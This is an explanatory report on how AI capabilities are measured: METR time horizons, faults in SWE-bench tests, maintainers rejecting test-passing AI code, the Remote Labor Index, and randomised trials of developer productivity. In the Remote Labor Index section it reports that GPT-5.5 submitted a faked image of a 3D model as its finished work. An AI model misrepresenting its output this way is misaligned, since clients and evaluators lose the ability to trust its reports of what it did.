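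METR published a larger update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on abilities that matter for AI research. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons now double every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold a year. In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon for the end of 2026, then raised the guess to over 100 hours in March. A working week of about 40 hours falls between the two forecasts.

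Results were much weaker on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Planners have little reason to apply the 3.6-month doubling to work that involves deciding what to build. Ten days later, METR published *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot of a more direct approach that randomly assigns people to different models.

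### What a horizon does not mean

A time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Anthropic's statement that Fable 5.2 can work for days on a problem therefore doesn't mean that the model has a time horizon of days.

METR bases its human times on professionals who have about five years of experience on average but don't already know the code, like new hires or freelancers. If a developer who wrote the billing page can fix the tax error in 30 minutes, a newcomer might need two hours. METR would count this as a two-hour task, so an agent with a two-hour horizon could fail half of the jobs that the team's own experts finish in 30 minutes.

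METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, while much real work depends on earlier conversations, other people and goals that no program can score. So an eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do half of a professional's job. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it grades the whole result instead of running automatic tests. Maintainers also often reject code that passes its tests.

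The 50% success rate is an average across tasks that vary widely in how reliably a model completes them. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying a failed task helps only if it is one of those with mixed results.

This also complicates a popular interpretation of the curve, in which an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute of human work. Later analyses concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that success rates across many different tasks can't establish whether it does. If some tasks are harder than others, the risk can appear to fall even when it is constant within each task. A manager therefore can't use the curve to tell whether an agent that has completed the first half of a long job without failing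 is now safer to leave alone.

Another difficulty with very long horizons is that long jobs tend to be collections of shorter ones. METR wouldn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task. Cotra points out that nobody can sensibly divide the debugging of one failing test among several people, but a month-long software project usually breaks into parts. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks and keep good records, teams of them might make progress on projects of almost any size. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months.

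### How much the answer depends on the tasks

METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its results. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from spring 2026, Greenblatt estimates that models have a 50% horizon about 20 times longer than on METR's suite when a software task is easy and cheap to check and needs no new ideas. A factor well above 100 is plausible, though Greenblatt had previously expected only about four. On tasks picked at random from an AI company's internal work, the horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's suite.

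With these factors applied, Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would become about 240 hours, or six working weeks, on easily checked tasks and four to six hours on a company's internal tasks. The model's horizon could therefore differ 40- to 60-fold between the two kinds of task.

Agents do better on tasks that are easy to check because they can write tests and keep changing their code until the tests pass. A bad decision does little lasting harm, since the tests reveal it and the agent can try again. This method works especially well for copying an existing program, because the agent can compare its output with the original's. Companies also find it easier to train models on easily checked tasks.

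Greenblatt tried this on two software projects that would each take a person between 3 and 30 years. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, after an hour or two of written guidance and some later reminders. One result beat or nearly beat a large proprietary program in some respects, but it fell short in others and had bugs, missing features and low-quality code. On an AI research task that needed good ideas, the agents made only a few days' to just over a week's progress. These are one researcher's trials and guesses, but the contrast fits METR's later results on judgement.

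The planning team can use the same distinction. If the team wants to move the billing system to a new framework while keeping every invoice identical, the result is easy to check, so an agent may manage far more of the work than one would expect from METR's horizon. If the team wants a billing page that customers find less confusing, no test can show whether the agent has succeeded.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between METR-style horizons and real work is much wider than Greenblatt's factor of two or three. In Naam's comparison, METR-style horizons at 80% success are 33 times OpenAI's figure for its internal work and 41 times Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would suggest.

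The benchmark horizons in Naam's comparison, however, are extrapolated from another index rather than measured by METR, and using the 80% level makes the gap look especially wide. Suppose a model has a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 1 on METR's suite, but five hours and a slope of 0.4 on messy internal work. The gap is 2.4-fold at 50% success, close to Greenblatt's estimate. At 80%, the horizons are three hours and about nine minutes, a 19-fold gap. Impossible tasks, an objection that Naam discusses, could widen the gap further, because no model could have an 80% horizon if more than a fifth of tasks at every length were impossible. Naam's comparison is still a good reason not to use benchmark horizons to plan work that has to succeed most of the time.

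### Whether other measures show the same acceleration

METR's suite consists of tasks that a program can score, so the faster growth since 2024 might be peculiar to those tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, provides a check that doesn't depend on METR's task lengths. It combines many benchmarks into one score, using a statistical model that estimates how difficult the tests are and how able each AI model is. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 about 150. Unlike hours of human work, these points have no meaning outside the index.

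Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each series and checked how well each predicted the next six months. For all but WeirdML, a single straight line predicted poorly, and two separate lines did best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as older models. Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so the exact rate remains uncertain.

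WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, so the model can't keep testing and correcting its work the way Greenblatt describes. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions, but notes that the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

The acceleration is therefore probably not an artefact of METR's task suite. It could still be limited to work that a program can check, because the three measures that show it consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where companies can train models against automatic scoring.

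A further acceleration may have begun in October 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR found this acceleration in the AECI, Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores. The finding is part of the evidence for METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress has doubled. Outsiders can't check much of the rest because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

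A high rank on the ECI doesn't guarantee good work, either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

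## Benchmark scores compared with work that experts accept

The models that lead a benchmark can still fall short of an employer's standard, as they did in Epoch AI's test, partly because a program usually grades the benchmark. A program can check only what someone thought to write a test for, while the expert who has to maintain the result also cares whether it is readable and does what the customer meant. METR has measured how far program and expert judgments differ on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test whose scores AI companies routinely quoted when launching models from 2024 until early 2026.

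### How SWE-bench Verified marks a change

Each of the benchmark's 500 tasks comes from an issue that someone once resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix, and has to edit the code. It doesn't see the tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the two sets of tests that a program then runs:

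- Tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it. In the billing example, one of these would check that the affected customers pay tax only once.
- Tests that passed both before and after the human fix. These would check that everyone else's bills haven't changed.

The agent succeeds at a task only if every test in both sets passes. A model that succeeds on 300 of the 500 tasks scores 60%, even if its code is untidy.

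"Verified" refers to a clean-up of an older benchmark, SWE-bench. OpenAI had 93 developers check 1,699 of the older tasks and discarded 68% of them, mostly for vague descriptions or unfair tests. The tasks it kept were small. The developers estimated that 196 would take under 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

A score also depends on the software around the model. On another subset of SWE-bench, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early setup and 28.3% with a better one.

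### Why OpenAI stopped using it

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. Its staff selected 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these tasks had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

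In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require details that the description doesn't mention. The tests for one task in pylint, a program that checks Python code, require a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests cover additional features. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one fault, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three.

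The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. If all of them were impossible without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most 84%, so the leading models were already near that limit.

The 12 projects are public, and AI companies train models on public code, so some models had already seen some of the tasks or their fixes. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or the task's exact wording. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could give details of both when given only a task's identification code.

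GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included details from the release notes of a later version of the project, such as a setting that the tests required but the task description omitted. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of the score, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months. Exposure during training may not explain all 31 solutions, but a forecaster could no longer tell whether a gain of a few points meant better coding.

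OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80% must be passing some of the broken ones, which can happen because some tests check too little and accept incomplete fixes.

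### What maintainers accepted

In March 2026 METR published a study of how often project maintainers would accept code changes that pass the tests. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Two of them work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

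METR mixed in 47 human pull requests that the projects had merged, and didn't tell the maintainers who had written what. The maintainers either accepted each pull request or asked for changes, as they would in a normal review. They couldn't run the usual automatic checks on the old code, so METR told them that the changes had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests in a pull request, which made things easier for the agents.

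The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human pull requests, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's attempts, the adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human pull requests as at least four-fifths of the way to acceptance, so much of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches.

METR counted every AI change that failed the automated tests as a rejection. This seems fair, because when maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 tasks, they found a valid change for only one task. On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the automated score.

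| Comparison | Automated score minus acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| All three projects, adjusted | 24.2 points |
| All three projects, unadjusted | 34.9 points |
| scikit-learn, adjusted | 18.3 points |
| Sphinx, adjusted | 23.3 points |
| pytest, adjusted | 43.1 points |

The first two rows imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, while maintainers accepted its work on about 23%, or 33% after adjusting for how strict they were with human work. So maintainers rejected about six in ten of the changes that passed the tests, or about four in ten after the adjustment. METR describes this share as "roughly half".

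The adjustment is rough. The maintainers may have recognised some of the human code, since it's now part of their projects, and this could have raised the 68% baseline. A lower baseline would make the adjusted gap smaller. But the gap is large in all three projects, so I would be surprised if an inflated baseline explained most of it.

### Why maintainers rejected code that passed

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes: the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions, it broke other code, or it didn't properly fix the original problem. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as saying that "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections were for basic functional errors, so style preferences don't explain the whole gap.

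Maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes that passed the tests varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional errors among its passing changes. Claude Opus 4 passed on 60 tasks, up from 51, yet maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work, because many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now passed them with poor code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on only three more tasks, or 63, but wrote better code.

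The automated score rose sharply at one release, while experts' acceptance of the work barely changed. At the next release, the improvement was mainly in something the score doesn't measure.

METR also estimated that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, but the evidence is weak. The standard error is 5.5 points, and the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR includes only models that were the best available at release. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the score. Forecasters can expect a gap between acceptance and the automated score but have little reason to expect it to widen.

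### Why the gap is not a fixed limit

METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model dates from 2025, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their code after review.

On a team with a working review process, a rejected change may still get merged after revision. If a reviewer can write "use the existing tax function" and get an acceptable change ten minutes later, the rejection has added only one round of review. METR suggests that a future study compare how long agents and people take to produce a finished change.

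The Decoder reports that Joel Becker, one of the researchers, responded to the findings by arguing that even a gap of two to ten times closes quickly if AI capabilities double every three to six months. In METR's data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments, which METR calls a sevenfold overstatement. Seven is a little under three doublings, so closing that gap would take 8 to 17 months at Becker's pace.

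This assumes that the maintainers' measure doubles as fast as the others, which METR's data can't establish. Even if it does, the test scores will also have risen by then, so someone who reads the newest score as a measure of acceptable work would still overestimate current models by about a year of progress.

### Building the maintainer's standard into the score

Lu and colleagues designed FrontierCode to measure acceptance directly. Besides using ordinary tests, they run the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code. Those tests should fail, because a test that passes there can't detect the fault. They also limit which files the agent may change and by how much. A language model judges style and design against criteria that the maintainers wrote. Another model adapts the tests to the names the agent chose, to avoid the `get_annotation` problem.

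One task requires a new function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of each long warning and printed the other lines the old way. The output was correct, so ordinary tests would have passed. But if someone later changed where the function sends its text, only the first line of each long warning would move, and the maintainer had made this flaw a reason to reject the submission.

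For version 2.0, Cognition drew tasks from 55% more projects and added 43% more blocking criteria. The reference solutions change 67% more files on average than in version 1.1. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness, such as fixing every instance of a fault when the request mentions only one. Prompts are deliberately informal, whereas other coding tests often spell out every requirement. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on this harder version.

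This score is probably a better guide to acceptable code than SWE-bench Verified, but it isn't an acceptance rate, because no maintainer reads each submission. It also depends heavily on which tasks are in the set. On the first version, Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

Cognition also keeps the tasks private, which protects them from ending up in training data but prevents the kind of public audit that exposed the faults in SWE-bench. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels that benchmark "Flawed", while its *FrontierCode 1.1* has the label "Not enough info".

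### Whole jobs in other professions

Most professional work has no equivalent of a test suite, so researchers have to pay experts to judge it. In OpenAI's GDPval, experts in each field write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade each result as a whole. OpenAI considers this expensive but increasingly necessary. METR suspects that scores on a related benchmark, GDPval-AA, can mislead people who read them as a measure of usefulness at work, just as SWE-bench scores can.

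The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI systems on complete freelance jobs. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects in 23 fields, including software, architecture, data analysis and video animation. Together they represent over 6,000 hours of paid work. Scale AI puts the median project at about 11.5 hours and $200.

An agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished job. Human evaluators compare its work with a paid professional's work on the same brief. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they think a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The figures below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the last column converts each rate into a number of projects.

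| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The last three results, from July 2026, show fast progress from a low base, but better models don't account for all of it. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), the July agents worked in pairs. One did the job, and the other inspected the files as a demanding client would and sent them back for correction until it accepted them or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project and the other two models $50, so the three results aren't quite comparable with each other either.

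The same report describes an attempt to replace the human evaluators with AI. The AI judges put the models in roughly the right order but overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold and Opus 4.8 about 2.5-fold. In one 3D modelling job, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked image of its work, which an evaluator could detect only by opening the 3D model itself.

Even when the automation rate is low, some of the failed work may be useful. A job that is 90% right counts as a failure, though a professional might finish it in an hour. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave partial credit for tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. How close they are to being usable depends on how much work it takes to supply what's missing.

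For the team of ten, the Remote Labor Index is mainly a warning about unsupervised work. Much of the index has little to do with coding, and the July results predate both Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### One correct answer and consistent correctness

All these scores are averages over tasks, and a high average can hide how often a model fails at something it can usually do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested this with 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in families of four close variants. The researchers asked 18 models each question several times.

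The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, and with several attempts they could solve at least one question in every family. But when Kelly and colleagues required correct answers to every variant on every repeated attempt, the average fell to 85.8%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the best result, 92.4%, to GPT-6.2 Astra. The lowest result among 12 representative models was 18.6%, although all 12 could solve at least 98.5% of the families when given several attempts.

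Small error rates add up when a job has many steps. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes four steps without an error 89% of the time and 20 steps only 54% of the time.

Real errors are rarely independent. In this test, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so a user who avoided such questions would see far fewer failures. The researchers also chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and they allowed no tools, whereas a coding agent can run tests and catch some of its own mistakes. The results therefore don't give an error rate for coding, but they show why a team should try an agent on the same kind of job several times before leaving it unsupervised.

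### What a gain in score can predict

Benchmark scores are better for ranking models than for measuring how much usable work the models will do. Cognition tested eight models on two versions of FrontierCode, and the results can be used to check this claim.

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
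| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

In 24 of the 28 possible pairs among the eight models, the same model leads on both versions. The size of the lead is much less stable. Opus 5.5 scores 1.2 times as much as Kimi K3 on version 1.1 and 2.6 times as much on version 2.0. Neither ratio measures how much Opus 5.5 would raise a team's output. Similarly, the AI judges on the Remote Labor Index got the order about right but the amounts badly wrong.

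Even the ranking of models by benchmark score can mislead when the models are close or come from different companies. In METR's study, GPT-5 came second of the five models on the automated tests, but its code quality was much worse than the Anthropic models'. Its time horizon, which METR roughly estimated from the maintainers' decisions, was level with that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the oldest of the five.

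The team of ten is comparing Fable 5.2 with Fable 5.1, from the same company. The newer model scored about 50% higher on FrontierCode, a demanding test, which is good evidence that it writes better code. But that doesn't mean reviewers will accept 50% more changes. If they already accept 70% of the agent's first attempts, because most of the team's jobs are easier than FrontierCode's, even a perfect model could only raise acceptance to 100%, an increase of 43%.

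The team could get a more relevant figure by copying METR's method on a small scale. Both models would attempt the same 30 issues from the team's history. Reviewers would see the results mixed with some of the team's own past changes, and would accept or reject each one without knowing where it came from. If they accepted 24 changes from one model and 21 from the other, the difference could easily be luck.

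## Randomised trials of developers with and without AI

A randomised trial can estimate how much sooner developers finish their work with AI, because chance decides who may use it, or on which tasks. Apart from luck, the two groups then differ only in whether AI was allowed, and the confidence interval shows how much luck could matter. Simply comparing people who use AI with people who don't can't settle the question, because keen users may be faster anyway and developers tend to use AI on the jobs that suit it. A blind review of 30 past issues could show the team which model writes more acceptable code, but not how much time its developers save.

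Researchers can randomise either tasks or people. To randomise tasks, they have each developer list upcoming tasks, then flip a coin for each one to decide whether the developer may use AI. Every developer works both with and without AI, so one unusually fast person doesn't distort the comparison, and a few people can supply hundreds of tasks. But this design misses any gain from reorganising the week around AI. Randomising people can capture that gain, but it takes far more participants because developers' output varies so much. Some companies randomise whole teams, so that colleagues who share code have the same tools.

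### The early Copilot trials

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial in May and June 2022 in which 45 of 95 freelance programmers, chosen at random, had access to Copilot. Everyone had to write a simple web server that passed 12 tests, and they earned more for finishing faster. The 35 people in each group who finished took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without. The researchers call this 55.8% faster, meaning 55.8% less time, or a speed uplift of 2.26. The confidence interval runs from 21% to 89% less time, or an uplift of between 1.3 and 9.

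The exercise was small and self-contained, and the training data for Copilot's model probably included many similar programs. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed three trials that companies ran on their own staff in 2022 and 2023, with 4,867 developers in total. Their main measure of output is the number of pull requests a developer completes each week. Many developers who were offered Copilot did not use it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks, and reminders later raised this to 42.5%. The researchers therefore scale up the difference in output between developers with and without access to estimate the effect on those who used the tool. If offering it raised output by 10% and led 40% of developers to use it,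 the estimated effect on users would be 25%.

The scaling magnifies the noise too. The intervals below are the estimates plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

| Trial | Increase in completed pull requests | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27% | 2% to 53% |
| Accenture | 18% | −19% to 55% |
| Anonymous electronics manufacturer | 54% | −30% to 138% |
| Combined | 26% | 6% to 46% |

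The combined result is good evidence that autocomplete helped, but weak evidence of how much. Accenture abandoned another trial after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. The estimate from that trial was a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 points, and including it lowers the combined figure to 21%. Developers can also submit more pull requests without doing more work, by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a larger share of changes after developers adopted Copilot, but at Accenture a smaller share of attempts to compile the code succeeded.

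*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial at another large company in which developers were about 21% faster with AI. By the end of 2024, the main trials all suggested a gain.

### METR's trial in early 2025

METR wanted to know whether the gain would hold for experts doing their own work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025. They worked on large open-source projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and they had contributed to those projects for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour.

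Each developer listed real issues that needed work and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each issue. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none, and most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers recorded their screens, submitted the work for normal review and reported the time they spent, including time on changes that reviewers requested. Because the issues were listed before the random assignment, developers could not raise the measured output by writing longer code or splitting a pull request.

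Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw difference was 34%, but random assignment had put slightly harder issues on the AI side, so the researchers used the developers' advance forecasts to correct for this.

Almost everyone had expected the opposite result. METR also collected forecasts from 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, who knew how the trial worked and could earn money for accurate predictions.

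| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Equivalent speed uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 1.64 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured result | +19% | 0.84 |

### Why the tools slowed these developers down

The researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings and used 84 of those hours, covering 74 issues. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent time instead on writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it, and were idle somewhat more. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9% of their time and waiting took 4%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they accepted.

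Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they probably used it where it didn't help. They also knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add, and the slowdown was greater on the issues they knew best. The other three were the size and complexity of the projects, unreliable AI output, and unwritten knowledge that the models lacked.

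The evidence was mixed or missing for ten other possible causes and pointed against six more. For example, only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and METR saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. These subgroup comparisons are only suggestive because the study had so few developers.

The result applies to experts using early-2025 tools on mature projects. Becker and colleagues think those tools could have substantially sped up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. One participant warned in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that citing the result even three months later would be a mistake.

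### The gap between belief and measurement

Developers may keep misjudging how AI affects their speed even after it stops slowing them down. In METR's trial, they were good at telling long tasks from short ones, and their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they were wrong about the effect of AI, even after weeks of using it. One possible reason is that AI made the work easier, and easy work can feel fast. Some developers reported less effort, but METR found no clear evidence that they were trading speed for ease.

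Developers can also underestimate the gain from AI, so subtracting a fixed amount from every self-report would not correct the error. In the 2022 trial, participants estimated a gain of 35%, but Peng and colleagues measured 55.8%. Perhaps people underrate a tool on a quick exercise with visible tests and overrate it on complicated work, but two trials can't establish this.

Other studies show a similar pattern to METR's. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed studies of AI coding assistants published since 2023. Findings based on opinion were largely positive, while objective or statistically tested findings included many more neutral and negative results. The studies used 187 different measures of productivity, typically about five per study, so the reviewers couldn't combine the results into one average effect. METR's staff reported the smallest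 gains in value of any group in METR's 2026 survey, possibly because they knew about the gap between opinion and measurement.

### The repeat in late 2025

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code were spreading quickly. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten had taken part in the first trial. The 47 new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

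| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both late-2025 intervals include zero, so neither result alone establishes a speedup. A rough calculation from the intervals suggests that the change from 19% longer to 18% shorter is somewhat larger than chance would usually produce. But only ten of the original 16 developers returned, and conditions had changed in ways that could affect the result.

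METR (2026) calls its data only very weak evidence of how much the speedup had grown, though it thinks developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before. The main problem is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI.

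Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the slowest, the finished ones make work without AI look faster than it was.

Agents also made time harder to record. If a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent, an hour on other work and 20 minutes checking the result, the task takes 30 minutes of the developer's time but 90 minutes from start to finish. Reporting 90 minutes hides most of the saving, and a developer running several agents at once may not know how much time they spent on each task.

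### How withheld tasks lower the estimate

In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. AI cuts six of them to 3.6 hours each and the other four to one hour each.

- For all ten tasks, AI reduces the total from 40 hours to 25.6. That is 36% less time, or a speed uplift of 1.56.
- If the developer withholds the four tasks that AI speeds up most, the total falls only from 24 hours to 21.6. The trial then finds 10% less time, or an uplift of 1.11.

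Random assignment still allows a fair comparison on the tasks that enter the trial, but it can't correct for the tasks that developers leave out. Recruiting more developers who behave the same way would make the estimate more precise without removing this bias.

The bias is smaller if only some people withhold tasks. If four of ten such developers hold back their best AI tasks, the trial would show a 29% time saving instead of 36%. METR also expects the bias to be limited, because withholding seems to affect a minority of tasks and developers. But the missing people include some of the heaviest users of AI, whose gains may matter most for a forecast.

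Task selection was already a problem in the first trial, before late 2025. The participant who warned against citing that trial had withheld tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Large, open-ended new work, where AI might have helped more, was also hard to describe clearly enough to submit. So the first trial may have overstated the slowdown across all the developers' work.

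*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, gives a rough idea of how much selection could matter. It estimates that AI reduced task time by 6% across the whole late-2025 sample. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer with the largest estimated gain saved 25%. If half of the tasks and half of the developers are missing from the sample, and the missing ones resemble those with the largest gains in the data, the estimated saving rises to about 20%, an uplift of 1.25.

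TFD uses assumptions that favour a large speedup and doesn't present 20% as a best guess. The highest figure for any one developer is also partly due to luck. The true figure could still be higher, though, because the data wouldn't include a 20-hour job that AI finishes in two hours if nobody submitted one.

### Other ways to run the experiment

METR lists six alternatives. The costs below combine its own warnings with problems that the earlier trials brought to light.

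| Design | What it improves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay | More people comply and submit all their tasks | Expensive, and a short spell may not resemble normal work |
| Observational data | Covers ordinary work, including heavy users of AI | No random assignment, so other causes are hard to rule out |
| Questionnaires | Cheap, and can ask about value as well as time | People misjudge their own gains |
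| The same fixed task for everyone | Nobody can withhold a task | The task may be unlike the developers' own work |
| Tests of agents working alone | No need for people to work without AI | Measures capability instead of uplift |
| Randomising developers instead of tasks | Less reason to withhold particular tasks | More people may refuse to join, and the estimate is less precise |

Randomising developers is the least promising for heavy users of AI. Someone who dislikes doing half of their tasks without AI is unlikely to accept a trial that may forbid it for all of them. Microsoft had a milder version of this problem in 2023, when it ended its Copilot trial early because people in the comparison group wanted the tool. Observational studies avoid this problem, and by 2026 they covered tools that the trials had missed. For example, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026)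 examines Microsoft's rollout of these agents.

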